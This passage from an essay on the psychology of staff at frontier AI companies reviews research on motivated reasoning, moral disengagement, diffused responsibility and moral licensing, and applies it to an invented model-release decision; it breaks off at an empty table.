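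People's preferences can also affect which moral principles they apply. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, Uhlmann and colleagues (2009) asked Americans whether it would be right to push one man to his death to save a hundred people. In one version, the man was called Tyrone Payton and the hundred were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was called Chip Ellsworth III and they played in the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The names suggested race, but the researchers did not mention it. Liberal participants approved more of sacrificing Chip than Tyrone, while conservatives treated the two about equally. In a further study, about military attacks that would kill civilians, conservatives accepted the deaths more readily when the civilians were Iraqi than when they were American, while liberals' judgments depended less on nationality.

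Both groups could defend their answers with a respectable principle, either that saving more lives justifies a death or that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve, but they differed in when they applied these principles. Participants who saw both versions of a dilemma tended to apply the principle from their first answer to the second, which suggests that they did not approve of a double standard once they could see it.

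Participants in these studies had political sympathies at stake but no money. Staff at an AI company could have both. An employee might argue that releasing her own company's model early lets society adapt to it, yet call a rival's early release reckless. The two models may carry different risks, but if they do not, she is applying the principle only to her own company.

### Advisers and debaters

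In many jobs, people's pay depends on what they recommend. In *Bribing the Self* (2020), Gneezy and colleagues had advisers recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a commission if they recommended a particular one. Some advisers learned about the commission before they assessed the investments, and others learned about it after their assessment but before their recommendation. Both groups would earn the same by lying, but only the first could let the commission influence their assessment. That group more often recommended the investment that paid the commission. So some advice that looks dishonest seems to come from advisers who have first persuaded themselves, much as the students in the lawsuit did.

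In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) studied international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured their assigned side and grew more confident in its position, even though they were experienced and knew the assignment was random. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted despite an hour of hearing the opposing arguments and a tenfold increase in the reward for accurate answers.

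Debaters have a stake because they want to win, but they also spend their preparation time thinking of arguments for one side, and that alone might shift their beliefs. A large replication of an older kind of experiment makes this more plausible. Psychologists had long believed that people who argue against their own view change their minds only if they feel they chose to do it, because only then does the act threaten their good opinion of themselves. Kunda used this difference as evidence of a motive. Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested for this difference with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. People who wrote an essay against their own view ended up closer to the essay's position than people who wrote about something neutral, but stressing that they were free to refuse made no significant difference.

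An employee who drafts the case for a launch may therefore come to believe it even if she owns no shares.

### What people without a stake would conclude

In the 1970s, critics of this research argued that psychologists could explain their results without any motive. Even a person with no stake should doubt a surprising claim, and what surprises her depends on what she already believes. Kunda describes students who took a test for a fictitious enzyme deficiency. Students who were told they had it rated the test as less accurate than students who were told they did not. The first group may have been protecting themselves from bad news, but students generally expect to be healthy, which gives them a reason to doubt a test that indicates otherwise.

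A small calculation with invented figures shows how strong this objection is. Two safety testers, neither of whom owns equity, hear that a new test has found a dangerous fault in a model. Both had thought it 80 per cent likely that the test was sound. A sound test reports a fault whenever there is one and never otherwise, while a broken test reports a fault half the time at random. The test therefore had a 0.9 chance of reporting a fault if there was one (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), and a 0.1 chance if there was none (0.2 × 0.5). The first tester, who has worked on many similar models, began 90 per cent confident that this one had no fault. The second is new and began at 50 per cent. Bayes' rule gives each tester's new estimate that there is a fault:

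first tester: (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50 per cent

second tester: (0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90 per cent

The two testers also disagree about whether the test is sound. The first now thinks this is only 44 per cent likely, while the second still puts it at 80 per cent. A colleague who saw the first criticise a test that the second accepts might suspect her of protecting the launch date, even though both testers reasoned correctly from what they believed before.

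Some researchers try to separate the effect of a motive from that of earlier beliefs by finding people who share the beliefs but lack the motive. Kunda had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little. Coffee drinking made no such difference among men, who presumably held similar views about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article.

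Assigning the stake at random is a better answer. Two groups formed at random will, on average, begin with the same beliefs, so any lasting difference between them must come from what the experimenter did. Klein and Kunda's quiz and the lawsuit experiment both used random assignment. The moral dilemma experiments could not fully do so, because researchers can't randomly assign people to be liberals or conservatives. Uhlmann and colleagues tried to create a preference by exposing some participants to words about patriotism, but experiments of that kind have often failed to replicate.

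Random assignment rules out earlier beliefs without always isolating the motive, as the table shows.

| Experiment | What chance decided | What might explain the result besides a self-serving motive |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | Each student's side, and whether she knew it while reading | Reading from one party's point of view, which could bias someone with no money at stake |
| Hidden payment | Whether choosers saw what the stranger would get | Inattention or reluctance to make an effort |
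| Moral dilemmas | Which version participants saw | Beliefs about race or war that liberals and conservatives already held |
| Commission | When advisers heard about it | Reluctance to contradict an assessment already made |
| Debates | Which side debaters argued | Time spent thinking of arguments for one side |

These alternatives matter to anyone who wants to blame the employee, since inattention is a lesser fault than self-deception, but they matter less to an outsider deciding how much to rely on her judgement. If arguing for one side biases people even without a selfish motive, her judgement is biased in either case.

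### The same conditions inside AI companies

None of these experiments tested AI company staff. They show that certain conditions bias belief, and several of those conditions exist at frontier AI companies.

Many employees have a very large financial stake. The hypothetical option holder has thousands of times more at stake than someone dividing a few dollars, but that doesn't make her thousands of times more biased, because she can only favour conclusions she can make look reasonable. A large stake may also make her more careful, since a serious accident could destroy the value of her shares. If Kunda's suggestion is right, though, she might put some of that care into a more elaborate defence of what she already wants to believe.

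The evidence about the most serious risks is also ambiguous. Testers can count how often a safeguard blocks a dangerous request, but they can't measure how much safer the world is because one company leads. If Kunda is right, a personal stake should distort beliefs most on questions whose answers nobody can measure. An employee who is reliable about the safeguard could therefore still be unreliable about the company's effect on the world.

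Sales staff are paid to persuade customers that a model is dependable, and policy staff are paid to persuade officials that the company can manage its risks. They resemble the debaters, except that they argue the same side every day and usually chose the employer whose case they make. The mechanism also works in the other direction. Specialists whose job is to make a model fail collect evidence every day that it is dangerous, and may come to think it more dangerous than it is. A company that hears from both groups could still reach a sound decision if neither can overrule the other without giving reasons.

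AI staff may be less susceptible to this effect than the participants in most of these experiments, who were students or online volunteers making one quick decision among strangers. Engineers have months to think, relevant expertise and colleagues who can correct them. But the debaters were also skilled at arguing, and colleagues who own the same shares may miss the same errors.

Measuring the effect of equity on AI staff directly would be difficult, because companies do not hand out shares at random. If a survey found that the employees with the most equity were also the most confident that their company does good, the equity might be the cause. But people who joined early often hold the most valuable shares, and they may have believed in the company from the start, so the prior-beliefs objection would still apply. A better study would compare people who joined in the same month to do the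 same work, but whose grants came to be worth very different amounts only because the company revalued its shares between their offer letters.

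## Moral disengagement and passing responsibility to others

An employee can also accept that a launch could hurt people and still keep a clear conscience, if she concludes that the harm is small or that preventing it is someone else's job. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the mental steps that let people act against their own standards without blaming themselves. In his theory, people usually keep to their standards because they expect to feel guilty if they break them. When they disengage, they stop expecting guilt in one particular case, but they still hold the standard and may apply it strictly the next day.

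### Eight ways to avoid blaming oneself

Bandura described eight mechanisms of disengagement. A developer could use any of them about the same release, as these invented statements show.

Some mechanisms of moral disengagement change how an employee sees the act itself. In moral justification, she presents it as serving a good purpose: "We have to ship this so that a careful company stays in front." In euphemistic labelling, she gives it a milder name: "It's only a research preview." In advantageous comparison, she compares it with something worse: "Social media companies never tested anything."

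In other forms of moral disengagement, an employee plays down her own part in a decision. She displaces responsibility when she assigns the decision to someone with authority: "The release lead set the date, and I just ran the tests." She diffuses responsibility when she spreads it across a group: "Forty people signed off on this."

She can also minimise, ignore or distort the consequences: "Anyone who wanted that information could have found it with a search engine."

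The remaining mechanisms concern the people who get hurt. In dehumanisation, she stops thinking of them as people: "We're talking about 0.01 per cent of traffic." In attribution of blame, she holds them responsible for the harm: "If you take medical advice from a chatbot, that's on you."

Decades before Bandura, the sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described five techniques that roughly correspond to his mechanisms. In *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957), they argued that most young offenders accept ordinary morality but have learned ways to excuse breaking it. They thought these excuses often come before the offence and make it possible.

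| Sykes and Matza's technique | What the person claims | Closest of Bandura's mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | "It wasn't up to me" | Displacement and diffusion of responsibility |
| Denial of injury | "Nobody was really hurt" | Minimising consequences; euphemistic labelling |
| Denial of the victim | "They had it coming" | Attribution of blame; dehumanisation |
| Condemnation of the condemners | "My critics are no better" | None exactly; advantageous comparison is nearest |
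| Appeal to higher loyalties | "I did it for something more important" | Moral justification |

Bandura's list has no exact match for Sykes and Matza's technique of attacking one's critics. An AI developer might use this technique by saying that people who warn about AI only want attention. Sykes and Matza have no separate technique for euphemism, which they treat as a way of denying injury, as when a boy says he "borrowed" a car he stole.

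Several of these mechanisms are forms of rationalisation because they require moral reasoning. For example, a developer who blames users needs some argument about what users owe themselves. Euphemism may not require an argument, since it can keep a developer from thinking about the harm.

A statement that matches an item on either list is not necessarily an excuse. If the release lead did set the date, a tester who says so is describing what happened. Bandura's definition also requires that the person act against her own standards. An engineer who believes military work is honourable is not disengaging when she does it, even if her colleagues are appalled.

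### Who disengages at work

Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, pooled the research on moral disengagement in workplaces of all kinds. How much people disengage depends partly on their character, including how honest, empathetic and prone to guilt they are, and partly on their surroundings. Abusive managers and office politics strongly encouraged disengagement, while ethical leadership and fair treatment discouraged it only weakly. If the same is true of AI companies, a bullying manager may have more effect on how readily staff make excuses than a chief executive who speaks well about the mission.

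Employees who were more morally disengaged also behaved worse, and the results fit Bandura's explanation of why. They were less likely to notice the moral side of a decision, judged misconduct less severely and expected to feel less guilt about it. After misbehaving, however, they felt more guilt and shame than others did. Disengagement therefore seems to make it easier to decide to misbehave more than it relieves guilt afterwards. Disengaged employees were also more likely to be thinking of leaving, which fits poorly with the idea that excuses help uneasy staff to stay.

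*Do ethics matter?*, a separate meta-analysis, estimates a correlation of −0.34 between moral disengagement and organisational citizenship behaviour (help that employees give beyond what their job requires). Squaring the correlation gives about 0.12, so differences in disengagement account for roughly 12 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. A correlation of this size could matter across a workforce of thousands, but it is little use for judging one employee.

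Researchers usually measure moral disengagement by asking people whether they agree with general statements. *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance* quotes one item from a widely used scale: people should not be held accountable for questionable acts that an authority figure told them to commit. Agreeing with this may indicate a general tendency to make excuses, but it does not show that someone made one about a particular launch. Researchers often use the same term for the tendency and the act.

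It is also uncertain whether moral disengagement causes misconduct or results from it. *Withstanding moral disengagement* examines how bad behaviour at work becomes routine, and treats disengagement as both a result of earlier misconduct and a cause of later misconduct. If that is right, a team that has rushed one launch may make excuses afterwards and find the next one easier to rush.

Misconduct in this literature can also be very different from what worries critics of AI companies. In *Perceived overall injustice and organizational deviance*, employees reported whether they daydreamed or deliberately worked slowly, which harms the employer, whereas someone who helps to rush out a model is working hard for her employer. *The suspension of morality in organisations* (Fida et al., 2024) discusses cases closer to rushing out a model, such as Facebook's $90 million settlement over tracking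 users who had logged out. Staff in such cases act together to serve the organisation's goals at the expense of its customers, and Fida et al. argue that individual disengagement is only part of the explanation.

### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it can be hard to find anyone responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing, where large teams build systems from parts that other teams made.

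In the invented release decision, suppose the company launches after two weeks of testing and the model then helps someone carry out a cyberattack. The engineers who trained the model had no say over the date. The testers reported what they had found in two weeks and left the decision to the release team. The release lead relied on their report, in which they had not recommended a delay. The chief executive approved the release lead's recommendation, and the board saw the date on a slide. Each of them can truthfully say that she did not decide to release a model that nobody had tested properly. The company released it because each person assumed that someone else was responsible for deciding whether the testing was adequate.

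A formal vote can still let each reviewer pass responsibility to the others. If all five reviewers vote yes on a launch that needs only three votes, none of them could have stopped it by voting no. But if that excused each reviewer, it would excuse all five, even though together they approved the launch.

A similar gap can open between what one person can do and what a group can do. Suppose that ten employees have doubts about the launch, and that each would have a 10 per cent chance of delaying it if she objected (the figures are invented). Each is right to think that she would probably fail. But if all ten objected and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed is

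1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

so together they would probably succeed. In a real company, the chances would not be independent. A release lead who ignores one objection may ignore them all, or may give way only when several people have complained. Either way, "I could not have stopped it" can be true of every employee and false of the employees as a group.

It also leaves open what each person should have done in her own role. The testers are responsible for making clear in their report what two weeks of testing could not cover, and the release lead is responsible for asking about those limits.

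*Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on the moral agency of AI developers, draws on Thompson's and Nissenbaum's work on the excuses that many hands make possible. It argues that the industry unjustifiably treats developers as central to the business of AI but marginal when moral questions arise. From earlier interview studies, the article concludes that developers do feel responsible for more than their assigned role. However, they lack a strong professional community that would examine their choices. A developer with doubts about a model may have only her manager to ask, whereas a doctor with doubts about a treatment can consult her profession's rules and colleagues outside her hospital.

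### Where developers place responsibility

In *Attributions of Ethical Responsibility by Artificial Intelligence Practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia and found that the practitioners assigned part of the responsibility for their work to others. The practitioners saw themselves as intermediaries between the powerful bodies that set a project's terms, the people who use the product, and systems that keep changing after they are built. They accepted some responsibility, but thought that these bodies, users and systems limited it.

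Later research largely confirms this. For *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 44 people, holding 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found the participants, who included managers, data scientists, researchers and consultants, through LinkedIn attendance lists for AI events. One participant, who sold AI tools for customer service, said that people build on one another's work until "no one has full accountability or understanding of the whole process".

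Many participants went further and held something other than a person responsible. When Anthis and colleagues discussed harms such as bias with them, the most common answer was that the data were to blame. Other participants rejected this, and one developer said that his peers could not close their eyes and blame whatever data they had received. Another participant first said that no specific group was responsible, then argued that only developers knew enough about the data to remove the bias. Her second answer, which conflicts with her first, is a reason for developers to accept more responsibility.

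When Anthis and colleagues asked about trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, participants consistently said that someone else should make them. One man in a senior AI policy role saw his job as setting out the competing aims so that others could choose between them. Some participants denied that there was a trade-off. One argued that ethics and profit never conflict because nobody would buy an untrustworthy model. He may be right about some customers, but his answer also meant he didn't have to say whether he would give up ethics or profit.

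A few participants took responsibility even when they or their companies stood to lose by it. When a government offered one man's company a project to automate university scholarship decisions, he blocked it himself and tried to persuade the government that it was a bad idea. The company stood to gain from the work, so self-interest does not easily explain his objection.

*Excuses, excuses* draws on three researchers' interviews with 40 developers of AI and data-science systems between February and October 2022. The researchers recruited people in several countries through LinkedIn and referrals from earlier participants. Seventeen developers said their occupation was neither ethical nor unethical, often because the field was too new for anyone to have thought about it. One admitted that he and his colleagues did not consider themselves unethical "only because we're not wondering" whether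 their work was ethical. Many also described their algorithms as tools that become good or bad only when someone uses them.

The same developers described making moral choices all day, including which data to keep, what a model should optimise and how much fairness to give up for safety. One said that no government would openly tell developers to benefit one group and disadvantage another, so developers ended up making that choice themselves. Someone who sees these decisions as purely technical can sincerely say she never faced a moral one. Bandura described people excusing themselves from a moral standard, whereas her failing is more that she did not notice the standard applied.

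Health care is a useful comparison because people in the field know that mistakes can injure patients. For *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics*, Nichol, Sankar and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 people at 15 American organisations that were building tools to predict, for example, which patients would return to hospital. They had approached 76 people between July 2019 and July 2020. Participants readily named possible harms, such as breaches of privacy, biased treatment and care that went to the wrong patients. They often attributed these harms to features they considered built into the technology or the business, such as models that nobody can fully explain. They differed widely on how far they thought it was their own job to prevent the harms.

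The team also sorted the developers' statements by whether they showed moral engagement or disengagement. Seventy per cent of participants said something that showed engagement, but most of them showed only awareness of a moral issue. Fewer accepted responsibility for it or identified something they could do. The researchers found eight kinds of disengagement, each of which played down the harm or moved responsibility elsewhere. Some people acknowledged a danger and then, in the same interview, explained why it was not theirs to deal with, so awareness of a harm is weak evidence that a developer will act on it.

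Some hesitant or divided answers are honest responses to a hard choice. In *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, Vaast (2025) interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023 about decisions where reasonable arguments supported opposite courses of action. A developer who says she can see both sides of releasing a model may be avoiding the question, or she may have understood that both sides have good arguments. Scoring all such answers as disengagement would penalise people for being honest.

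### Justifications before the first job

People may learn to pass on responsibility at work, but some can already do it when they arrive. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. Almost all had studied some ethics in their degree. When they ranked six listed considerations for choosing a job, they put pay first (average rank 2.31) and ethical concerns last (5.01).

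In the survey, students first said where they had applied, then how concerned they would be if their work served, for example, the military or a company that invaded people's privacy. Students who had applied to a company whose record conflicted with their stated concerns were then shown examples and asked what they thought. This is a better test of disengagement than a general questionnaire, because it compares what people did with standards they had just stated. Only 55 per cent of the students shown examples said that these made them less likely to apply.

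Among those who would apply anyway, around a fifth said that salary and prestige mattered more. A similar share said that they needed to know more about the company or role, and another made a moral argument, such as that no large company was free of the problem. Students who worried about mental health tended to hold users or lawmakers responsible. Others argued that someone else would take the job if they did not, an individual version of the claim that a less careful company would build the technology anyway.

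When students explained how concerned they were about each issue, Abdalla and colleagues classified the answers of 18 per cent of them as moral disengagement, the largest category. That figure depends on the researchers' judgement. One student they quote was not worried about mass data collection because she had nothing to hide, and they take this as a failure to understand surveillance. She may have misunderstood it, but if she sincerely thinks the harm is small, she is not breaking a standard of her own, and only someone who thinks the harm is large would say she is "minimising the consequences".

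Students also thought others in their field cared less than they did. Twenty-two per cent were strongly concerned about working for a company that violated privacy, but only 1 per cent thought strong concern was typical of people in computing. Thirty per cent had some concern about military uses, while 17 per cent thought people in the field did. A new employee who wrongly believes she is alone in her doubts has a reason to keep quiet, and her silence makes it easier for the next person to make the same mistake.

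Some of these students needed the money. One would accept "an internship from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless, and Canadians especially described being desperate for any job. Abdalla and colleagues do not treat the survey as representative, since it was small and its participants were unpaid volunteers. But it shows that some people can produce these justifications before any employer has taught them to.

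### When the lack of power is real

In developers' defence, they are often telling the truth when they say they lack the power to resolve an ethical problem. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 about ethical concerns they had raised themselves. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve these concerns, because they feared for their jobs or visas, or because the company rewarded other things. They tended to worry less about a product's design, which they had some influence over, than about how customers would use it, which they had little influence over. For example, an engineer may be able to fix a biased model but have no way to stop her employer from selling it to the police.

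Employees whose whole job is ethics face similar limits. Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, studied people responsible for ethical problems at Silicon Valley companies. These "ethics owners" had to work within their companies' existing beliefs, including that the market should decide and that most problems have a technical solution. Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found that such staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches. Their work was hard to measure, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they depended on. People who raised problems took a personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

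However, most of the 40 developers interviewed in 2022 had some power to act on a possible harm, if their answers were accurate. The interviewer asked 37 of them whether they could pause a project or withdraw part of a system while someone investigated. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the problem to a manager, and seven said they could not. Seven developers also knew of cases where developers had stopped a project for ethical reasons. People had more power if they were senior, and more while a system was still in development than after its release.

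Of the 35 developers who answered a further question about what people in their role should be able to do, 18 thought they should only be able to escalate a problem, while 16 thought they should be able to act on it directly. Those who preferred escalation had a respectable reason, although such a preference can also be a way to avoid responsibility. Withdrawing a system that people already rely on can itself cause harm, and these developers thought colleagues should weigh that harm together.

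Researchers who classify every "it wasn't up to me" as moral disengagement will blame junior staff for decisions that executives made. Accepting every such statement would also be a mistake, because it would overlook people who did have influence, such as a senior engineer who could have delayed a launch with one email.

### Telling an excuse from an accurate report

When someone says "I could not have stopped it", an interviewer should first ask about one particular decision. Suppose a tester on the invented release team says this about the two-week launch. The interviewer could ask who had the authority to delay it, whether the tester knew that at the time, and what she said to that person. Her account is probably accurate if she wrote to the release lead asking for six weeks and the lead refused, but probably inaccurate if the launch needed her signature and she gave it without comment.

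Documents and colleagues are better evidence of an interviewee's power over a release than her own memory. A release checklist will show whether testers could withhold approval, and records of earlier launches will show whether anyone ever had. Testers can have more power than they appear to, because if none has ever asked for a delay, nobody knows whether the company would refuse one. The interviewer should also consider that a formal right to object may be worth little if everyone who used it lost their job.

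Asking about credit can also help. A tester who calls a launch the executives' decision when it goes wrong, but says in her next job application that she delivered it, is changing her share of responsibility to suit herself. The comparison has to concern the same decision, because she may fairly take credit for the tests and decline blame for the launch date.

When an employee says she had no power to stop a launch, it also matters what she would have done with more power. Someone who was overruled can usually say what she wanted instead, such as four more weeks or a smaller first release. But if the employee would have launched on the same date anyway, her powerlessness is an excuse, even if it was real, because it played no part in her decision.

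The interviewer can also ask what the tester could still control. Even if she could not change the date, she could have written a clear report, refused to sign a misleading summary or asked to work on something else. If she did any of these, she probably did not use her lack of power to dismiss the whole problem. If she did none, fear could explain that as well as disengagement could, so the interviewer would have to ask what happened to people who complained.

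Most existing interviews cannot be used to check a developer's account of her authority against what happened at her company. The researcher who interviewed the 40 developers in 2022, for example, asked them not to discuss specific projects or companies, to protect them from their employers. Many might have refused to talk without this restriction.

### From these samples to frontier companies

None of these studies set out to sample staff at frontier companies. Nichol and colleagues interviewed people who made prediction tools for hospitals and insurers, and finished recruiting more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Anthis and colleagues spoke to people across the wider AI business, including consultants and a lawyer. Many of Abdalla and colleagues' students had applied to Alphabet or Meta, which both run frontier laboratories, but applying for a first job reveals little about how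 people behave once hired. The most recent interviews with working developers date from 2023. Participants also volunteered to talk about ethics, so they may think about it more than their colleagues do.

Some of the excuses in these studies would be harder to use at a frontier AI company. An engineer at Anthropic, which calls itself "safety-first", cannot easily say that AI is just a neutral tool. An employee with a large vested shareholding cannot claim to need the money as a student can, although someone whose visa depends on her job may still feel unable to leave.

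Other excuses would be easier for developers of frontier models. These models are general-purpose, so most harm from them happens after release, when people the developers never meet are using them. Widder and colleagues found that engineers had the least influence at that stage. A frontier model also involves many more people than a hospital's prediction tool, and review councils add others to whom an employee can leave the decision. But employees can also take objections to these councils, so a researcher would need to know how often the councils change a launch before deciding which effect is greater.

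Employees of frontier companies may also rely more on moral justification than on passing responsibility to others. A hospital software developer who says "I only build the tool" is playing down her role, whereas a frontier employee who believes her company's success will make AI safer has a reason to emphasise hers and to accept responsibility for a launch she thinks is right. An interviewer who listened only for people disowning decisions would record the frontier employee as morally engaged, whether or not her reasons were good.

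## Whether an ethical mission restrains staff or licenses them

Believing in her company's mission might lead an employee to test a model more carefully. It might also make her feel that her important work earns her some leeway. Researchers have found evidence of both reactions, mostly among online workers and students whose employers had much less ambitious missions than an AI company's.

### Business decisions and ethical decisions

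How people behave can depend on their decision frame, the kind of choice they think they are making. Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999), in *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, asked people to imagine managing a factory in an industry that had agreed to limit its pollution. Cleaning the emissions cost money, so a manager could save money by quietly breaking the agreement. Some participants faced no penalty for breaking it, while others ran a small risk of a small fine. The risk of a fine made participants less likely to keep the agreement. Those who faced it tended to see the choice as a business decision, whereas participants who faced no penalty were more likely to see it as an ethical one.

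Tenbrunsel and Messick argued that a penalty first affects what kind of decision people think they face. If they see an ethical decision, they ask what is right, and the size of the penalty matters little. People who see a business decision weigh the penalty against the gain, so only a large penalty will deter them.

Suppose an AI company takes $2,000 from the bonus of anyone who releases a feature before its tests are complete, and catches one offender in ten. Breaking the rule costs an employee $200 on average. If an early release would earn her $10,000, the rule has given her a reason to think of skipped tests as a cheap purchase, when before she might have asked whether skipping them was right. (All these figures are invented.)

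In *Ethical Fading* (2004), Tenbrunsel and Messick described how people can lose sight of the moral side of a decision and so act in their own interest without feeling that they have broken any standard. Like Bandura, they thought euphemism encouraged this. Repetition also encourages it, because each shortcut seems only slightly worse than the one before. People also misjudge what causes harm, for instance by overlooking the harm they do when they fail to act, and they see every situation from their own position. The argument was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often ethical fading happens.

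Fading differs from moral rationalisation, which requires moral reasoning. A release manager who argues that an early launch will benefit humanity is considering the moral question, even if she answers it to suit herself. If she is thinking only about whether every item on the launch checklist is complete, she has stopped seeing the moral question. A company that talks constantly about its mission may therefore have less fading than an ordinary software company but more rationalisation.

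Many decisions at AI companies have a moral side and a commercial side, and staff can choose which to mention. In *"Doing well by doing good"? Ambivalent moral framing in organizations*, Kreps and Monin (2011) distinguish how a person frames an issue to herself from how she frames it to others. A safety tester may want a delay because she fears that people will get hurt, but tell the release team that a public failure would lose the company customers, because she expects them to take that argument more seriously. A sales manager may do the reverse and present a revenue target as a service to society. Someone who read only the meeting minutes could wrongly conclude that the tester was less principled than the manager.

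A workplace can also shape how its staff frame a decision. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, had 128 employees of a large international bank toss a coin ten times and report the results. Each winning toss could earn them $20, and nobody could check their reports. Employees who had just answered questions about everyday matters such as watching television reported winning 51.6 per cent of their tosses, which is close to chance. Those who had just answered questions about their jobs at the bank reported winning 58.2 per cent.

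*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty* (Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo, 2019) used the same task with bank employees in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. It found no significant rise in dishonesty when people had been thinking about work. The first result may have been a chance finding, or it may be specific to one bank. Either way, it is unsafe to assume that thinking about a commercial job makes people dishonest, or that thinking about a job at a safety-minded company makes them honest.

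### Moral credit and moral consistency

Moral licensing means feeling freer to act badly after doing good or belonging to something good. Moral consistency is the opposite tendency, in which past good conduct or a good identity leads to more good conduct. Ong and colleagues, in *Does Working for a Socially Responsible Organization Make Employees More or Less Prosocial?*, describe two ways in which licensing might work. In the first, a good deed earns people moral credit that they can use to offset a bad one. In the second, a good deed gives people credentials that change how a later act looks. For example, a manager with a long record of delaying unsafe launches might think that her approval of a doubtful one must be reasonable because she is not someone who takes risks.

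Moral credentials are closer to rationalisation than moral credit is, because an employee who relies on her credentials does not see her action as wrong at all. An employee who relies on moral credit can still admit that what she is doing is slightly wrong.

People may also gain moral credit or credentials from what their group does. If so, an engineer at a company with an admirable purpose could feel licensed to behave badly without having done anything admirable herself. Psychologists who favour consistency expect her to behave better instead, because a job that serves others encourages her to see herself as someone who serves others, and people dislike acting against their self-image.

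### Workers who cheated a charitable employer

To find out which tendency is stronger at work, List and Momeni (2017), in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, first set out how an employer's good works could push a worker in both directions. In their model, a worker chooses an amount of cheating, X, to maximise

U = W − G(X, C) + B(X) − A(W, C) × X

Here W is her wage, C is what the employer spends on good works, B is what she gains from cheating and G is her guilt. A is how kind she thinks the employer is, which makes cheating less attractive. She will cheat until the gain from a little more cheating equals its cost to her conscience:

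∂B/∂X = ∂G/∂X + A

Good works raise A, because the employer seems kinder. But if they also make the worker feel better about herself, they can reduce the extra guilt from each act of cheating, ∂G/∂X. Cheating increases only if guilt falls by more than A rises. Suppose each false report costs a worker the equivalent of 5 cents in guilt and 1 cent in ingratitude. If good works change these to 2 cents and 2 cents, the total falls from 6 cents to 4 and she cheats more. If guilt falls only to 4.5 cents, the total rises to 6.5 cents and she cheats less. (These figures are invented.)

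List and Momeni then hired more than 3,000 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks, without telling them they were in an experiment. The job was to copy out ten scanned scraps of German text. Workers received a tenth of their pay in advance. They could cheat by keeping the advance and not finishing, or by reporting a legible scrap as unreadable. A tenth of the scraps really were unreadable.

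Among workers who were told nothing about the employer's charitable giving, 20.9 per cent cheated. Two other groups were told, after accepting the job, that the employer gave the equivalent of 5 per cent of its wage bill to UNICEF's education programmes. Of these workers, 25.9 per cent cheated, which is 5 percentage points, or 24 per cent, more. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* reports the same 24 per cent increase in its later journal version, based on more than 1,500 workers.

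When the employer described the gift as its own, 24.7 per cent of workers cheated, which was not significantly more than among workers who heard nothing. When it said it was giving on the workers' behalf, 27.1 per cent cheated, which was significantly more than in that same group. Moral licensing would predict this pattern, since the second message let workers think of the gift as partly theirs. But the difference between the two messages was not statistically significant.

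The employer's gift also seems to have encouraged minor cheating more than serious cheating. Workers who cheated after hearing about it did so on an average of 6.6 scraps, compared with 7.4 among cheaters who heard nothing, so total cheating rose by only 11 per cent. One would expect small lapses if people wanted to cheat and still think well of themselves.

Another group learned about the donation before deciding whether to take the job. This is closer to the position of AI company staff, who usually know the mission before they apply. In this group 22.6 per cent cheated, which was not significantly different from the rate among workers who heard nothing about a donation. However, about 95 per cent accepted the job in every group, so the donation hardly affected who took it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a company whose mission attracts some applicants and puts others off.

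### Why another team found the opposite

Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found that a company's good works made its workers more honest. They hired 697 people on an online labour market to make five market research calls for a company that sold glasses. The researchers owned all the phone numbers and made sure that nobody answered, so they knew which workers had made the calls and left the messages they reported. Some workers heard that the company gave a pair of glasses to a child in a developing country for every pair it sold, while others heard that customers got a second pair free.

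More than 60 per cent of the workers lied at least once. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Burbano and Chiles estimated that workers at the charitable company falsely reported 0.65 fewer calls out of five. Signing an honesty pledge had a similar effect (0.54 fewer calls), and combining the two added little. Neither reduced the number of workers who invented survey answers to claim a bonus.

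Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, tested the idea again with 3,907 workers and a different task, entering information on five websites that the researchers secretly controlled. Among workers told nothing about the employer's values, 22.0 per cent skipped at least one website and claimed to have completed it. The figure was 18.8 per cent among those told that the employer gave 5 per cent of its profits to the community and the environment, and 20.4 per cent among those told that it valued honesty and fairness. Neither difference was statistically significant. After adjustment for workers' characteristics, the differences were about 3 to 5 percentage points and the evidence was stronger. However, one of the adjustments, for how long each worker took, is questionable because skipping websites itself shortens the job.

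| Experiment | The employer's good works | How workers could cheat | Effect of the good works |
|---|---|---|---|
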